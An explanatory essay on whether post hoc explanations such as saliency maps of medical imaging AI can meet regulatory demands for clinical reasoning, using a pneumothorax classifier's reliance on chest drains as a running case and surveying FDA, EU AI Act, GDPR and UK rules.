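# Can post hoc explanations satisfy regulators' demands for clinically meaningful reasoning?

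## What a post hoc explanation is and what it would have to satisfy

Many medical AI systems reach their outputs through millions of calculations that no clinician could follow, so developers often attach an explanation. A post hoc explanation is one that a separate procedure produces after the model has given its output. It may be a heat map over an X-ray, a ranking of the patient's lab values by their influence on the output, or a paragraph of written reasons. Regulators and clinicians want the reasoning behind an output in terms that make clinical sense, and researchers disagree about whether a post hoc explanation can supply it.

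In a hypothetical case, a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, reports a pneumothorax on a patient's chest X-ray. This is a collapsed lung, in which air has leaked into the space between the lung and the chest wall. The software overlays a heat map, which researchers call a saliency map, highlighting the upper chest. The location is plausible because in an upright patient the air rises to the top and outer edge of the lung, as *Reading chest radiographs in the critically ill (Part I)* explains. But the highlighted area also contains a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to let the air out, and the map doesn't show whether the classifier responded to the air or the tube. In *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification*, Wollek, Graf and colleagues (2023) found that on some real X-rays, two different mapping methods highlighted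 a chest tube instead of the pneumothorax.

### From pixels to a flag

A classifier receives a film as a grid of brightness values. Wollek and colleagues shrank their films to 224 by 224 pixels, or about 50,000 numbers. The model multiplies these numbers by stored weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through simple functions, and repeats the process over many layers until it produces a score between 0 and 1 for each disease.

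During training, software sets the weights by comparing the model's scores with the labels on a large collection of films and adjusting each weight slightly to bring the two closer together. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, describe one widely used public collection of 112,120 films whose labels came from automatic text mining of radiology reports. Such a label records that a patient has a pneumothorax but not where the air is. Anything in the film that helps predict the label can shape the weights, including a chest drain.

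The manufacturer turns the score into a decision by picking a threshold, and the software flags every film that scores above it. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to US radiology regulation, gives figures for BriefCase, a pneumothorax triage tool cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. On 139 films with a suspected pneumothorax and 480 without, the tool had a sensitivity of 94.2%, missing about 8 of the 139, and a specificity of 90.8%, raising about 44 false alarms among the 480. A lower threshold would have caught some of the 8 but raised more false alarms.

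AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (often just AUC), measures the scores without fixing a threshold. Draw at random one film with the disease, $x^+$, and one without, $x^-$. AUROC is the probability that the diseased film gets the higher score $s$, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x^+) > s(x^-)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(s(x^+) = s(x^-)\big)$$

Random scoring would give an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. BriefCase's test films form 66,720 pairs of one positive and one negative film, and its AUROC of 0.969 means that the positive film scored higher in roughly 64,650 of them.

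AUROC measures only how well a model's scores rank cases, so a high AUROC does not mean the scores can be read as probabilities. Pedersen and colleagues fitted simple classifiers to the internal features of MedCLIP, a model pre-trained on chest films and medical text. For pneumothorax, the classifiers reached a respectable AUROC of 0.839, but their scores were overconfident, meaning that at a given score, fewer patients had the disease than the score implied.

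AUROC also doesn't show what produced the ranking. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a classifier on films in which most pneumothorax patients had a drain and most other patients had none. Its AUROC was 0.995 on test films where patients had both the drain and the disease or neither, and 0.23 on films where they had one without the other. In about three out of four pairs in the second set, the classifier ranked a patient with a drain and no pneumothorax above a patient with a pneumothorax and no drain. A manufacturer who tested only on the first set would have reported a nearly perfect AUROC.

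### Explaining a black box or building a readable model

A heat map comes from a second calculation run on a finished model. An interpretable model, such as a decision tree or a point score with a few terms, does not need a second calculation because people can read the first one. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) cites a stroke model that matched the most accurate machine learning methods and was as readable as the scoring systems clinicians already use. A similar model for pneumothorax might score the signs that radiologists look for and then compute its output from those scores alone.

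Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for interpretable models wherever the stakes are high. Rudin reasons that if an explanation matched the original model completely, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original, so a post hoc explanation must differ from the model somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and a clinician looking at a single heat map can't tell whether it is one of them.

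Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, start from the same premise, that an explanation is an approximation and loses information, but draw a milder conclusion. Since perfect accuracy is probably out of reach, they argue that researchers should measure how accurate an explanation is for a particular model, task or group of inputs, and ask whether that is enough for the purpose. They also warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim someone has to check. Researchers once treated attention, the mechanism by which some networks weigh parts of their input against each other, as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on it. The milder view seems right for a question as narrow as whether the score depends on the drain. A method that reliably detected this would be useful even if it left out much else, though someone would still have to show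 that it is reliable.

Making a model interpretable may or may not reduce its accuracy. Rudin calls this trade-off a myth, based mostly on work with tables of meaningful variables, and grants that interpretability is much harder to define for images. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, takes the trade-off seriously and worries that transparency rules could push developers toward less accurate models. Many of the tools now in radiology departments are black boxes, according to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for practicing radiologists, so the explanations clinicians see are mostly post hoc. Some products offer no explanation. Innolitics' *EFAI ChestSuite XR Pneumothorax Assessment System*, for example, describes a triage tool that flags the case as a whole and leaves the radiologist to locate the pneumothorax.

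An explanation can also be local, covering one output, or global, covering the model's behavior over many cases. The heat map in the drain case is local, so even if it correctly picks out the tube on this film, it doesn't show whether tubes drive the score on a few films or on most of them. To find out, someone would have to compare scores on films with and without drains across a whole collection. A regulator who clears a model for sale needs that kind of answer more than a clinician treating one patient does. Some methods let researchers add up local results over a cohort, but any errors in those results carry into the total.

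### Faithful maps and plausible maps

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two properties that people easily confuse: faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's output, and plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to a human.

Suppose the score came from the chest tube and the map highlights the tube. The map is faithful but clinically worthless for this patient. The clinician can already see the tube, which is there because somebody has diagnosed the pneumothorax. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, point out that a treated pneumothorax is usually benign while an untreated one threatens life, so a model that relies on drains works best where clinicians need it least. But the same map is valuable to anyone auditing the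 model. The radiologists in Wollek and colleagues' study said afterwards that the maps had helped them recognize the model's dependence on chest tubes.

Now suppose that the score again came from the tube, but the map highlights the edge of the lung, where a radiologist would look for air. This map is plausible but false, even if nobody intended to mislead. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, notes that a heat map can overlap a lesion because of the image's structure or how software prepared it, regardless of the evidence the model used. The review for radiologists describes this as the more worrying failure, because a reader cannot tell such a map from a faithful one by looking at it.

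Making heat maps match the disease more closely does not reliably make them more faithful. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, compared a standard brain MRI classifier with one whose modified training made its heat maps match the tumor more closely. On three tests of faithfulness, the modified version did better on one, worse on another and the same on the third.

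The opening case is harder than either of these, because the air and the drain are in the same part of the film and a broad highlight covers both. Rudin illustrates the difficulty with a photograph of a dog, for which the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". The maps show where the influential pixels are but not what the network did with them. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) reports a medical example, in which a model classified lung CT scans as benign or malignant with 86% accuracy. Its attention maps highlighted the nodules, as a clinician would hope, but did not reveal which parts of a nodule mattered.

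### What a radiologist's reasons contain

A radiologist explaining why a film shows a pneumothorax gives a different kind of answer, which begins with a finding. Jain, Kandula and colleagues (2025), in *Spontaneous Pneumothorax*, describe the key sign as a visible line, the membrane covering the lung, separated from the chest wall by a dark space with no lung markings. Often the cause is a small blister on the lung's surface that has burst and let air escape. This mechanism connects the film to the patient's history, since smoking can raise the risk up to twentyfold and chronic lung disease makes such ruptures more likely.

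The radiologist has also ruled out other interpretations. A fold of skin can look like the line, but it often extends beyond the chest, and lung markings are visible on its far side. A bulla, a large air pocket within the lung, tends to have a convex inner margin and may contain faint partitions. Catheters and ECG leads can also produce confusing lines.

No refinement of a heat map turns it into reasons like these, because an attribution describes only how much each region raised the model's score. "There are no lung markings beyond the line" is a claim about the patient. A colleague can dispute it, and an ultrasound or a CT scan can test the diagnosis based on it. The claim is also about something absent, and highlighting an empty area does not show that its emptiness was what mattered. Ruling out the skin fold means following the line past the chest wall and comparing two explanations for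 it, and a weight on each pixel does not express that comparison.

*Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* suggests that contrastive explanations, which name the most influential features and the values that would have changed the result, come closer to a physician's reasoning. This is probably right. If a model flags a pneumothorax on a chest X-ray, a radiologist can use the explanation "Without the chest tube, the score would have fallen below the threshold." But this only describes how the model behaves, so the radiologist still has to look for the pleural line that would indicate a pneumothorax.

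### Three things "satisfy" could mean

An explanation might satisfy a demand for reasoning by describing the model accurately, by helping a clinician decide well, or by meeting a legal duty. It can do one of these without doing the others.

Researchers can show that an explanation is faithful to a model only by testing the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that these tests should not involve human judgment at all, because a person who could recognize a faithful explanation would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

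Studies of clinicians are needed to show whether an explanation helps them, and their opinion of it is weak evidence. In Wollek and colleagues' study, three radiologists read 160 films with the model's prediction and then again with a saliency map added. They rated 47% of the maps from the better method useful. Across all the maps, their sensitivity went from 64% to 65%, and their specificity stayed at 84%. Three readers are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but the ratings alone would have suggested a larger one.

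An explanation can also help users without being true. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when a language model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the highlighted punctuation would make them suspicious, though no highlight would reflect the model's decision process. Similarly, a map of the chest film that highlighted the air for reasons unrelated to the score might still help a radiologist find a faint pleural line.

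In *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, all FDA staff, propose a sequence of checks that tests these properties separately. They would first test whether an explanation stays stable under small changes to the input, then its plausibility, then its fidelity (their word for faithfulness), and finally its usefulness, which requires a study with medical professionals. They set no pass mark for any check. In this order, a faithful map of a model that relies on the drain would score badly on plausibility and might never reach the later checks, even though it has exposed the flaw an auditor would want to find. For auditing, at least, fidelity should therefore come before plausibility. Lago and colleagues give a similar example, a map that correctly exposes a classifier's reliance on patient information in the background of the image, and they advise testing plausibility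 and fidelity independently.

Whether an explanation meets a legal duty depends on the wording of the rule. Ankolekar observes that neither the European Union's AI Act nor its data protection law specifies what a meaningful explanation requires in clinical practice, and describes a radiologist who has a malignancy score of 87% and a heat map but cannot answer when the patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer. A manufacturer could conceivably meet a documentation rule with a heat map that is neither faithful nor helpful. A faithful map might count for little under a rule about a device's intended use, tested performance and known limits.

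## What device and data laws require a manufacturer to explain

Neither US device law nor the EU's AI Act requires every manufacturer to explain how its system reached a particular output, although commentators often write that regulators "mandate explainability" for medical AI. Some legal duties concern information about the product as a whole. Others concern individual outputs, but they either exclude software that analyzes images or apply only when no human made the decision. None of these duties mentions faithfulness by name.

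### The US exemption for decision support

In December 2016 the US Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which took some clinical decision support out of device law. Clinical decision support is software that offers clinicians recommendations on prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Software that qualifies for the exemption needs no FDA clearance. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document, interprets the four criteria in the statute, all of which the software must meet:

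1. Its purpose is not to acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an ECG machine.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as practice guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It enables that professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

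The fourth criterion is the closest US device law comes to requiring reasons, but it is only a condition of the exemption. A company can still legally sell software that fails it, but the software is then regulated as a medical device. Black-box software does reach the US market this way.

The guidance is not binding either. It describes how the FDA currently reads the statute, and a company may take another approach if it satisfies the statute.

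### Why software that reads images cannot use it

The pneumothorax classifier fails the first criterion regardless of its explanation, because its input is an X-ray and the FDA considers software a device if it uses a medical image as an input. Measuring something in the image, identifying an abnormal structure and locating a suspected nodule all count as analysis. Analyzing a photograph taken for non-medical purposes also counts if the analysis has a medical purpose. The FDA lists software that detects and highlights abnormalities in an image as an example of a device. The classifier would still be a device with a better heat map, so the one US provision about reviewing the basis of a recommendation does not govern the products that come with heat maps.

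Whether the FDA regulates software as a device depends more on the software's input than on the clinical question. A radiologist's written report is medical information, so software that works from the report can avoid device requirements. The FDA's guidance describes a tool that turns a radiologist's findings into a proposed summary with a diagnostic recommendation, which a clinician then reviews and finalizes. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against this tool. If the tool also analyzed the image to produce the findings, the FDA would oversee it as a device.

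The FDA draws similar distinctions for the other kinds of data. One blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, while the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. Five consecutive intervals between heartbeats from a portable heart monitor's recording are also a pattern, even if the software finds them in the patient's record. The FDA acknowledges that there is a continuum between single and continuous samples.

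The FDA justifies this line mostly on historical grounds, since it has regulated products that analyze medical images or signals as devices for many years. One could also argue that a clinician can weigh a potassium level or a written finding unaided, whereas a raw signal means little until a machine has processed it. That argument is weak for X-rays, which radiologists read every day.

### What a clinician needs in order to review the basis

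For software that passes the first three criteria, the FDA recommends several kinds of information. Most of them describe the product:

- its purpose, intended users and patient population
- the medical information it takes as input, why each item is relevant, and how good the data must be
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies

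The remaining recommendation is that the output should give the clinician relevant information about the individual patient and flag what is unknown, such as a missing or corrupted input. The FDA adds that understanding how the software applied its logic to the patient will help the clinician. The software may, for example, have matched the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline or compared it with a reference database. These recommendations apply however complex the software is and whether or not it is proprietary. The FDA also warns against information overload and wants the information most relevant to the decision to come first.

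One example that passes is a tool for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. It uses a patient's age and average daily steps to list follow-up options, such as an office visit or a breathing test. The clinician sees both inputs, the measurement date, a summary of how the algorithm uses the inputs, and the patient's averages beside those of similar people in the underlying database. The tool also flags days with missing step counts. A clinician could have good reason to disagree with the software, such as knowing that the patient spent the week in bed with a sprained ankle.

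The FDA's counterexample is a tool that reads the medical record, including the latest mammography report, and lists follow-up options after a woman's annual mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The tool fails the fourth criterion, even though the labeling covers its purpose, users, patient population and outputs, and the decision isn't urgent. It fails because the clinician can't tell which information from the record or the report the software considered, whether the training and validation data were independent, or how the cases were distributed by site, breast density and ethnicity. Nothing identifies "the key variables that influenced the recommendations" either.

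That last reason seems to invite developers to attach a feature ranking, which a post hoc method could supply. The FDA does not address whether the ranking has to be right, but there is a good argument that it must be. Suppose the ranking credits the patient's age when breast density drove the recommendation. A clinician who checks the age has not reviewed the basis of the recommendation. The counterargument is that the statute concerns what the software is for, and the guidance contains no test of whether the explanation given for a patient is accurate. The guidance does mention that some developers may need usability testing, but such testing could show that clinicians understand an explanation without showing that it is true. The criterion therefore seems to depend on a faithful explanation without requiring anyone to demonstrate that the explanation is faithful.

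The FDA's passing examples mostly avoid the problem of whether an explanation is faithful to the model. In one, the software lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease by matching the patient to practice guidelines, and it shows how the patient's data fit the guidelines' criteria. In another, the software ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies and shows which studies best match the patient. In both, the software displays the matching it uses, or something close to it, much like the readable models that Rudin recommends. Faithfulness becomes a serious problem only when a developer uses an opaque model to produce the same display.

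### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. The statute did not change, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the revisions as incremental updates within the same framework.

The main change concerns software that offers a single recommendation, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Under the FDA's 2022 version, software that gave a specific output instead of a list of options failed the third criterion. The FDA still reads the criterion that way, but it now intends to exercise enforcement discretion, meaning it would not enforce the device rules, when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other requirements.

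In the examples, that leniency covers a tool that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA will oversee the tool as a device if it adds genetic variants with no established relevance or predicts an event within the next 24 hours. The change also makes the fourth criterion matter more, because a clinician who receives one recommendation doesn't have to consider alternatives, as they would when choosing from a list, and has mainly the stated basis to use in challenging it.

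The other change concerns urgent decisions. Under the 2022 guidance, software for time-critical use failed the third criterion. According to the National Law Review, the FDA removed most of that language in the 6 January text and now considers urgency under the fourth criterion. The 29 January reissue deleted a leftover reference.

Software that analyzes no images still counts as a device if it supports urgent decisions, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of its recommendation. In the FDA's reading, even an excellent explanation can't support independent review if the clinician has no time to read it. The FDA connects this with automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, which it expects to increase under time pressure. One of its examples of a device is a stroke tool that uses only the radiologist's reported findings and other patient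 information to indicate whether to transfer the patient to a major stroke center. A tool that read a report of a large pneumothorax and recommended immediate drainage would presumably be a device too.

### What the FDA asks about AI devices it reviews

Image classifiers go through device review instead. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports about 1,450 AI-enabled devices with US marketing authorization, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. Most came through the 510(k) pathway for moderate-risk devices, which requires the manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market in intended use, technological characteristics and performance testing. A manufacturer can meet that standard with evidence that the device performs well, and the standard does not require a separate explanation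 of each output.

In June 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) jointly published guiding principles on transparency for machine learning-enabled devices. The principles are voluntary, so they cannot create a duty on their own. They define transparency as how clearly a manufacturer communicates appropriate information to the relevant audiences, including a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. They define explainability as the degree to which a person can understand an explanation of that logic. The words "when available" allow for devices whose logic nobody can supply.

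The FDA built on them in its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The guidance uses "transparency" to mean that important information is accessible and that people can make practical sense of it. The FDA says this is hard because many models are opaque and rely on correlations in data that "may not map directly to biologically plausible mechanisms of action." One such correlation is between chest drains and pneumothorax.

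Despite this opacity, the draft does not require an explanation of every output. The FDA recommends that the device description in a marketing submission state that the device uses AI, describe its inputs and outputs, and explain how the AI serves the intended use. The manufacturer should also describe the users and their training, how far the device automates the current workflow, and how the outputs will be used in clinical care.

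Heat maps appear in a list of things a user can configure, as an example of a visualization that can be turned on or off, along with overlays and quality indicators. A manufacturer whose product has such a feature should describe who configures it, how users know which settings are active, and how it might affect their decisions. The last item could be demanding, since a heat map can affect a radiologist's decision without describing the model correctly. But it applies only if the manufacturer has chosen to include such a feature, which nothing in the description requires.

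The draft is not yet in effect, even as a recommendation. For fiscal 2026, the FDA put finalizing it on the B-list, the second tier of the agency's guidance priorities. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October 2026 that finalizing it had become a top priority for fiscal 2027. The FDA also plans to draft guidance on generative AI that year.

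### A discussion paper that tests competence

Generative AI, which produces text or other open-ended content, is hard to regulate under this system because a developer can't test every conversation. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper indicates what kind of evidence the FDA is considering, but it is not guidance, even in draft. The FDA says it does not intend the paper to change policy or communicate what evidence it expects in future submissions, and it leaves open whether it has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses.

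*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes a grid for judging risk. One axis is what the software does and how independently, with steps running from non-directive information through information that directs action and action under a professional's supervision to full autonomy. The other axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Lenz compares the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risk, which weighs the probability of harm against its severity.

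A device can rank high on one axis and low on the other. In the FDA's examples, as Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) recounts them, autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than autonomously starting a clot-dissolving drug order for a stroke. Advice on whether chest pain warrants a trip to the emergency department carries high risk although it is "just information." A developer can't lower the risk by adding a line telling the user to talk to a doctor.

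The user's ability to check the output also affects the risk. According to the law firm WSGR, the FDA points out that a measurement function that only informs can still be risky if users can't independently assess whether its output is correct. The same output may carry a different risk for a patient than for a professional, or for a generalist than for a specialist. This resembles the idea behind the fourth Cures Act criterion, but the concern here is whether users can tell that the answer is right, which a clinician can sometimes do without knowing how the software reached it.

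For evidence before sale, the FDA considers an approach that resembles the way medicine licenses doctors. The first part is benchmarking: running the finished product, as configured for users, through large sets of standard tests outside the clinic. Innolitics lists ten elements in four groups:

- **Safety:** recognizing emergencies and escalating them; staying within the intended scope, including under manipulation; and expressing appropriate uncertainty or deferring to a clinician.
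- **Clinical proficiency:** medical knowledge; gathering and analyzing information; calculations such as doses; and communication.
- **Generalizability:** giving reliable answers across repeated runs and rewordings; and performing well across groups of patients.
- **Agentic conduct:** planning, handling tool errors and stopping for human approval before irreversible actions, for software that carries out multi-step tasks.

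None of the ten elements, as Innolitics tabulates them, scores whether an explanation is faithful, though several come close. The communication element covers automation bias and coercive language, so a persuasive but poor explanation could count against a product. The uncertainty element treats false confidence on contested or outdated information as a safety failure. Tests of rewording and input order could expose a model whose answer depends on something irrelevant. But a model that always gives the right answer for a reason it never mentions, and attaches a fluent textbook rationale, could do well on all three. The tests would catch a false rationale only where it led to a bad answer or bad communication.

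This may be a deliberate consequence of the comparison with doctors. Examiners judge a physician's knowledge and conduct, and the public accepts treatment from people whose brains nobody can inspect. The analogy is weaker than it looks because examiners know roughly which human skills go together, so a doctor who handles a hundred varied cases well will probably handle the next one. A model meant to detect pneumothorax could instead learn to detect the chest drains used to treat it. It could then pass many tests but miss the condition in untreated patients, who matter most. Benchmarks guard against this only if they include those patients.

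The second part, clinical confirmation, is partly an answer to that worry. It could take five forms, in rising order of rigor and patient exposure:

1. retrospective evaluation on real patient inputs
2. shadow deployment, in which the software runs during real care but clinicians don't see its output
3. standardized encounters with trained actors
4. review of real cases by clinicians
5. a prospective study, sometimes a randomized trial

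The FDA does not expect every product to need a prospective study. WSGR reports that the agency also raises the possibility of evaluating the human and the AI as a team, instead of the AI alone. An explanation that improved the team's decisions would then count in the product's favor, even if it did not accurately describe how the AI reached its output.

The FDA also suggests that it could accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, through repeated benchmarking, clinicians' review of sampled outputs and checks for declining performance. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested this before for other devices but has been reluctant to do it in practice. Lenz also notes that the paper does not discuss how developers should define the design requirements that would determine the pass marks.

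The FDA's policy on generative AI devices is far from settled. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but key guidance came only years later. It warns that formal policy on generative AI could also take months or years. It adds that the grid's relation to the existing device classes is unclear, and that the grid does not establish whether a developer's software is a device at all. The FDA took comments until 19 October 2026 and received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

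The number of generative devices the FDA has authorized depends on the definition used. In June 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the agency did not appear to have authorized any. Innolitics, however, cites UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, which uses a language model for conversation but a fixed protocol for medical decisions. If that description is accurate, the manufacturer could explain those decisions by stating the protocol's rules.

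### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, usually the manufacturer, and the deployer, such as a hospital. Its main duties apply to high-risk systems, and a system can be high-risk under either of two annexes. Annex I lists existing product laws, including the Medical Device Regulation. AI that is itself a device under that regulation, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale. The Medical Device Regulation requires such an assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so a pneumothorax classifier would normally be high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses that are high-risk whatever product law applies. Most are outside medicine, but they include emergency patient triage.

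Article 13 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that its operation is "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately." Providers must also supply instructions covering, among other things, the intended purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and human oversight measures. The two items closest to explanation are required only "where applicable": a description of the system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output, and information that enables deployers to interpret that output.

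How much this demands depends on what "interpret" means. The radiologist in Ankolekar's example has a malignancy score of 87% and a heat map. On a narrow reading, the radiologist can interpret the score after learning how often patients with that score have cancer, which populations the manufacturer tested the system on, and where it tends to fail. On a broader reading, the radiologist also needs to know why this patient scored 87%. The text fits the narrow reading better. It makes the description of explanatory capabilities conditional, which would be odd if every system had to have them, and most of the other items describe the system in general. The broader reading has some support, since a user who can't tell whether a tumor or a scanner artifact produced a score may struggle to use it "appropriately." But a manufacturer that documented performance well and didn't explain individual outputs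 could reasonably argue that it had complied.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to deliver the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. These duties apply only as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Correct interpretation should take into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available. A heat map could be one of these tools, but the article does not require a particular tool or set a standard of accuracy for it. A false map would still be awkward for a provider, because it could leave the overseer less able to recognize when to override the system.

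Commentators most readily describe Article 86 as a right to explanation. It entitles a person to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation covers the system's part in the procedure but does not extend to the model's internal reasoning. A hospital might satisfy much of this requirement by explaining that software ranked the patient as less urgent, that a nurse reviewed the ranking, and which symptoms and vital signs determined the decision.

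Article 86 also covers only the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, with one category excepted, a limit that many summaries omit. It excludes medical devices that are high-risk solely because of Annex I. A patient whose cancer a mammography classifier missed would therefore have no claim under the article, while a patient whom emergency triage software sent to the back of the queue might have one. Pneumothorax triage tools such as BriefCase reorder a radiologist's reading list, and it is arguable either way whether that makes them emergency patient triage systems.

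These duties are not yet in force for medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, moved the date for AI covered by Annex I from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The new date for Annex III uses is 2 December 2027. Article 86 has little practical effect before then, because it depends on the rules that class a system as high-risk.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed, as part of a revision of device law, to move medical devices from Section A to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act. Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly to products in Section B, and their content would reach devices only through later rules under device law. The Omnibus did not make that move, so devices remain in Section A with the 2028 date. The Commission's proposal is separate legislation and would change the duties if the Parliament and the Council adopted it. The Medical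 Device Regulation on its own requires evidence of safety and performance and detailed instructions for use, but has no article on explaining individual outputs.

### Data protection and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person can ask whether they are subject to automated decision-making and, at least in the cases that Article 22 covers, obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved." The duty to answer falls on the controller, the organization that determines why and how to process the data. In health care this will usually be the hospital, so the manufacturer may have no direct duty to the patient, but the hospital can hardly answer without the manufacturer's help.

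Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It ordinarily does not apply when a radiologist reads the film and makes the diagnosis. But in the SCHUFA case of 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on the score. By analogy, if a hospital's doctors nearly always followed a triage score, their nominal review might not take the score outside Article 22. The Court has not decided such a medical case, and a clinician who examines the evidence is in a different position from a lender who applies a cutoff.

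In Case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court ruled on what a controller has to explain. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached it. The Court held that a person in this position is entitled to a concise, intelligible and easily accessible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to obtain the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

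The Court suggested that a controller might meet the standard by telling the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. That would be a contrastive explanation, like telling a radiologist how the score would change without the chest tube. A company that invokes trade secrets must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which balances the interests and decides how much the person may see.

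Of these texts, the ruling comes closest to requiring faithfulness. The phrase "actually applied" rules out an explanation that describes some other procedure, however convincing. But the Court was concerned with the procedure and principles behind a credit score, and it did not say how closely an approximation must match a complex model or how to check the match. If challenged, a controller that used a post hoc explanation would have to defend the explanation's accuracy without an agreed measure.

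### The UK's risk-based approach

The MHRA has explored explainability through its AI Airlock, a program in which manufacturers and the regulator work through the difficulties of particular AI devices before settled rules exist. The program's workshop report records that exploration, but it is not policy and creates no legal requirements for manufacturers.

BS/AAMI 34971, a standard from British and American standards bodies, gives manufacturers more concrete guidance. It applies the ISO 14971 risk management method to machine learning and treats limited explainability as one more risk to assess and control. Where full explainability is impossible, the standard accepts a justification together with measures that reduce the risk. For the pneumothorax classifier, a manufacturer might document why it can't trace individual scores, then test the model on patients without drains, restrict its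 use and monitor its errors. This approach seems sensible, and those tests could reveal more about the drain problem than a heat map would. However, manufacturers may find it easier to write a vague justification than to run a good test.

US and UK regulators discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI at an industry conference in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. The current texts that impose duties or make recommendations compare as follows.

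| Duty or recommendation | Who owes it to whom | Individual outputs? | Faithfulness? | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Cures Act, fourth criterion: enable review of the basis | Software maker to clinicians, as a condition of exemption from device law | Yes, the basis of each recommendation | Implied at most; no test | Since December 2016; current FDA guidance from January 2026; image analysis can't qualify |
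| US, Canadian and UK transparency principles | Manufacturer to users and other audiences; voluntary | Partly: logic "when available" | No | Since June 2024 |
| FDA draft guidance on AI devices: device description | Manufacturer to the FDA; nonbinding | Only if the product has a display such as a heat map | Not among the listed items | Still a draft in October 2026; a priority for fiscal 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 13: transparency and instructions | Provider to deployer | Must allow interpretation of outputs; explanatory features "where applicable" | Not stated | 2 August 2028 for medical devices |
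| AI Act, Article 14: human oversight | Provider to deployer, for the people overseeing the system | Yes, correct interpretation and the ability to override | Not stated | 2 August 2028 for medical devices |
| AI Act, Article 86: explanation of a decision | Deployer to the affected person | Yes, the system's role and the decision's main elements | Not stated | In practice from 2 December 2027; Annex III uses only |
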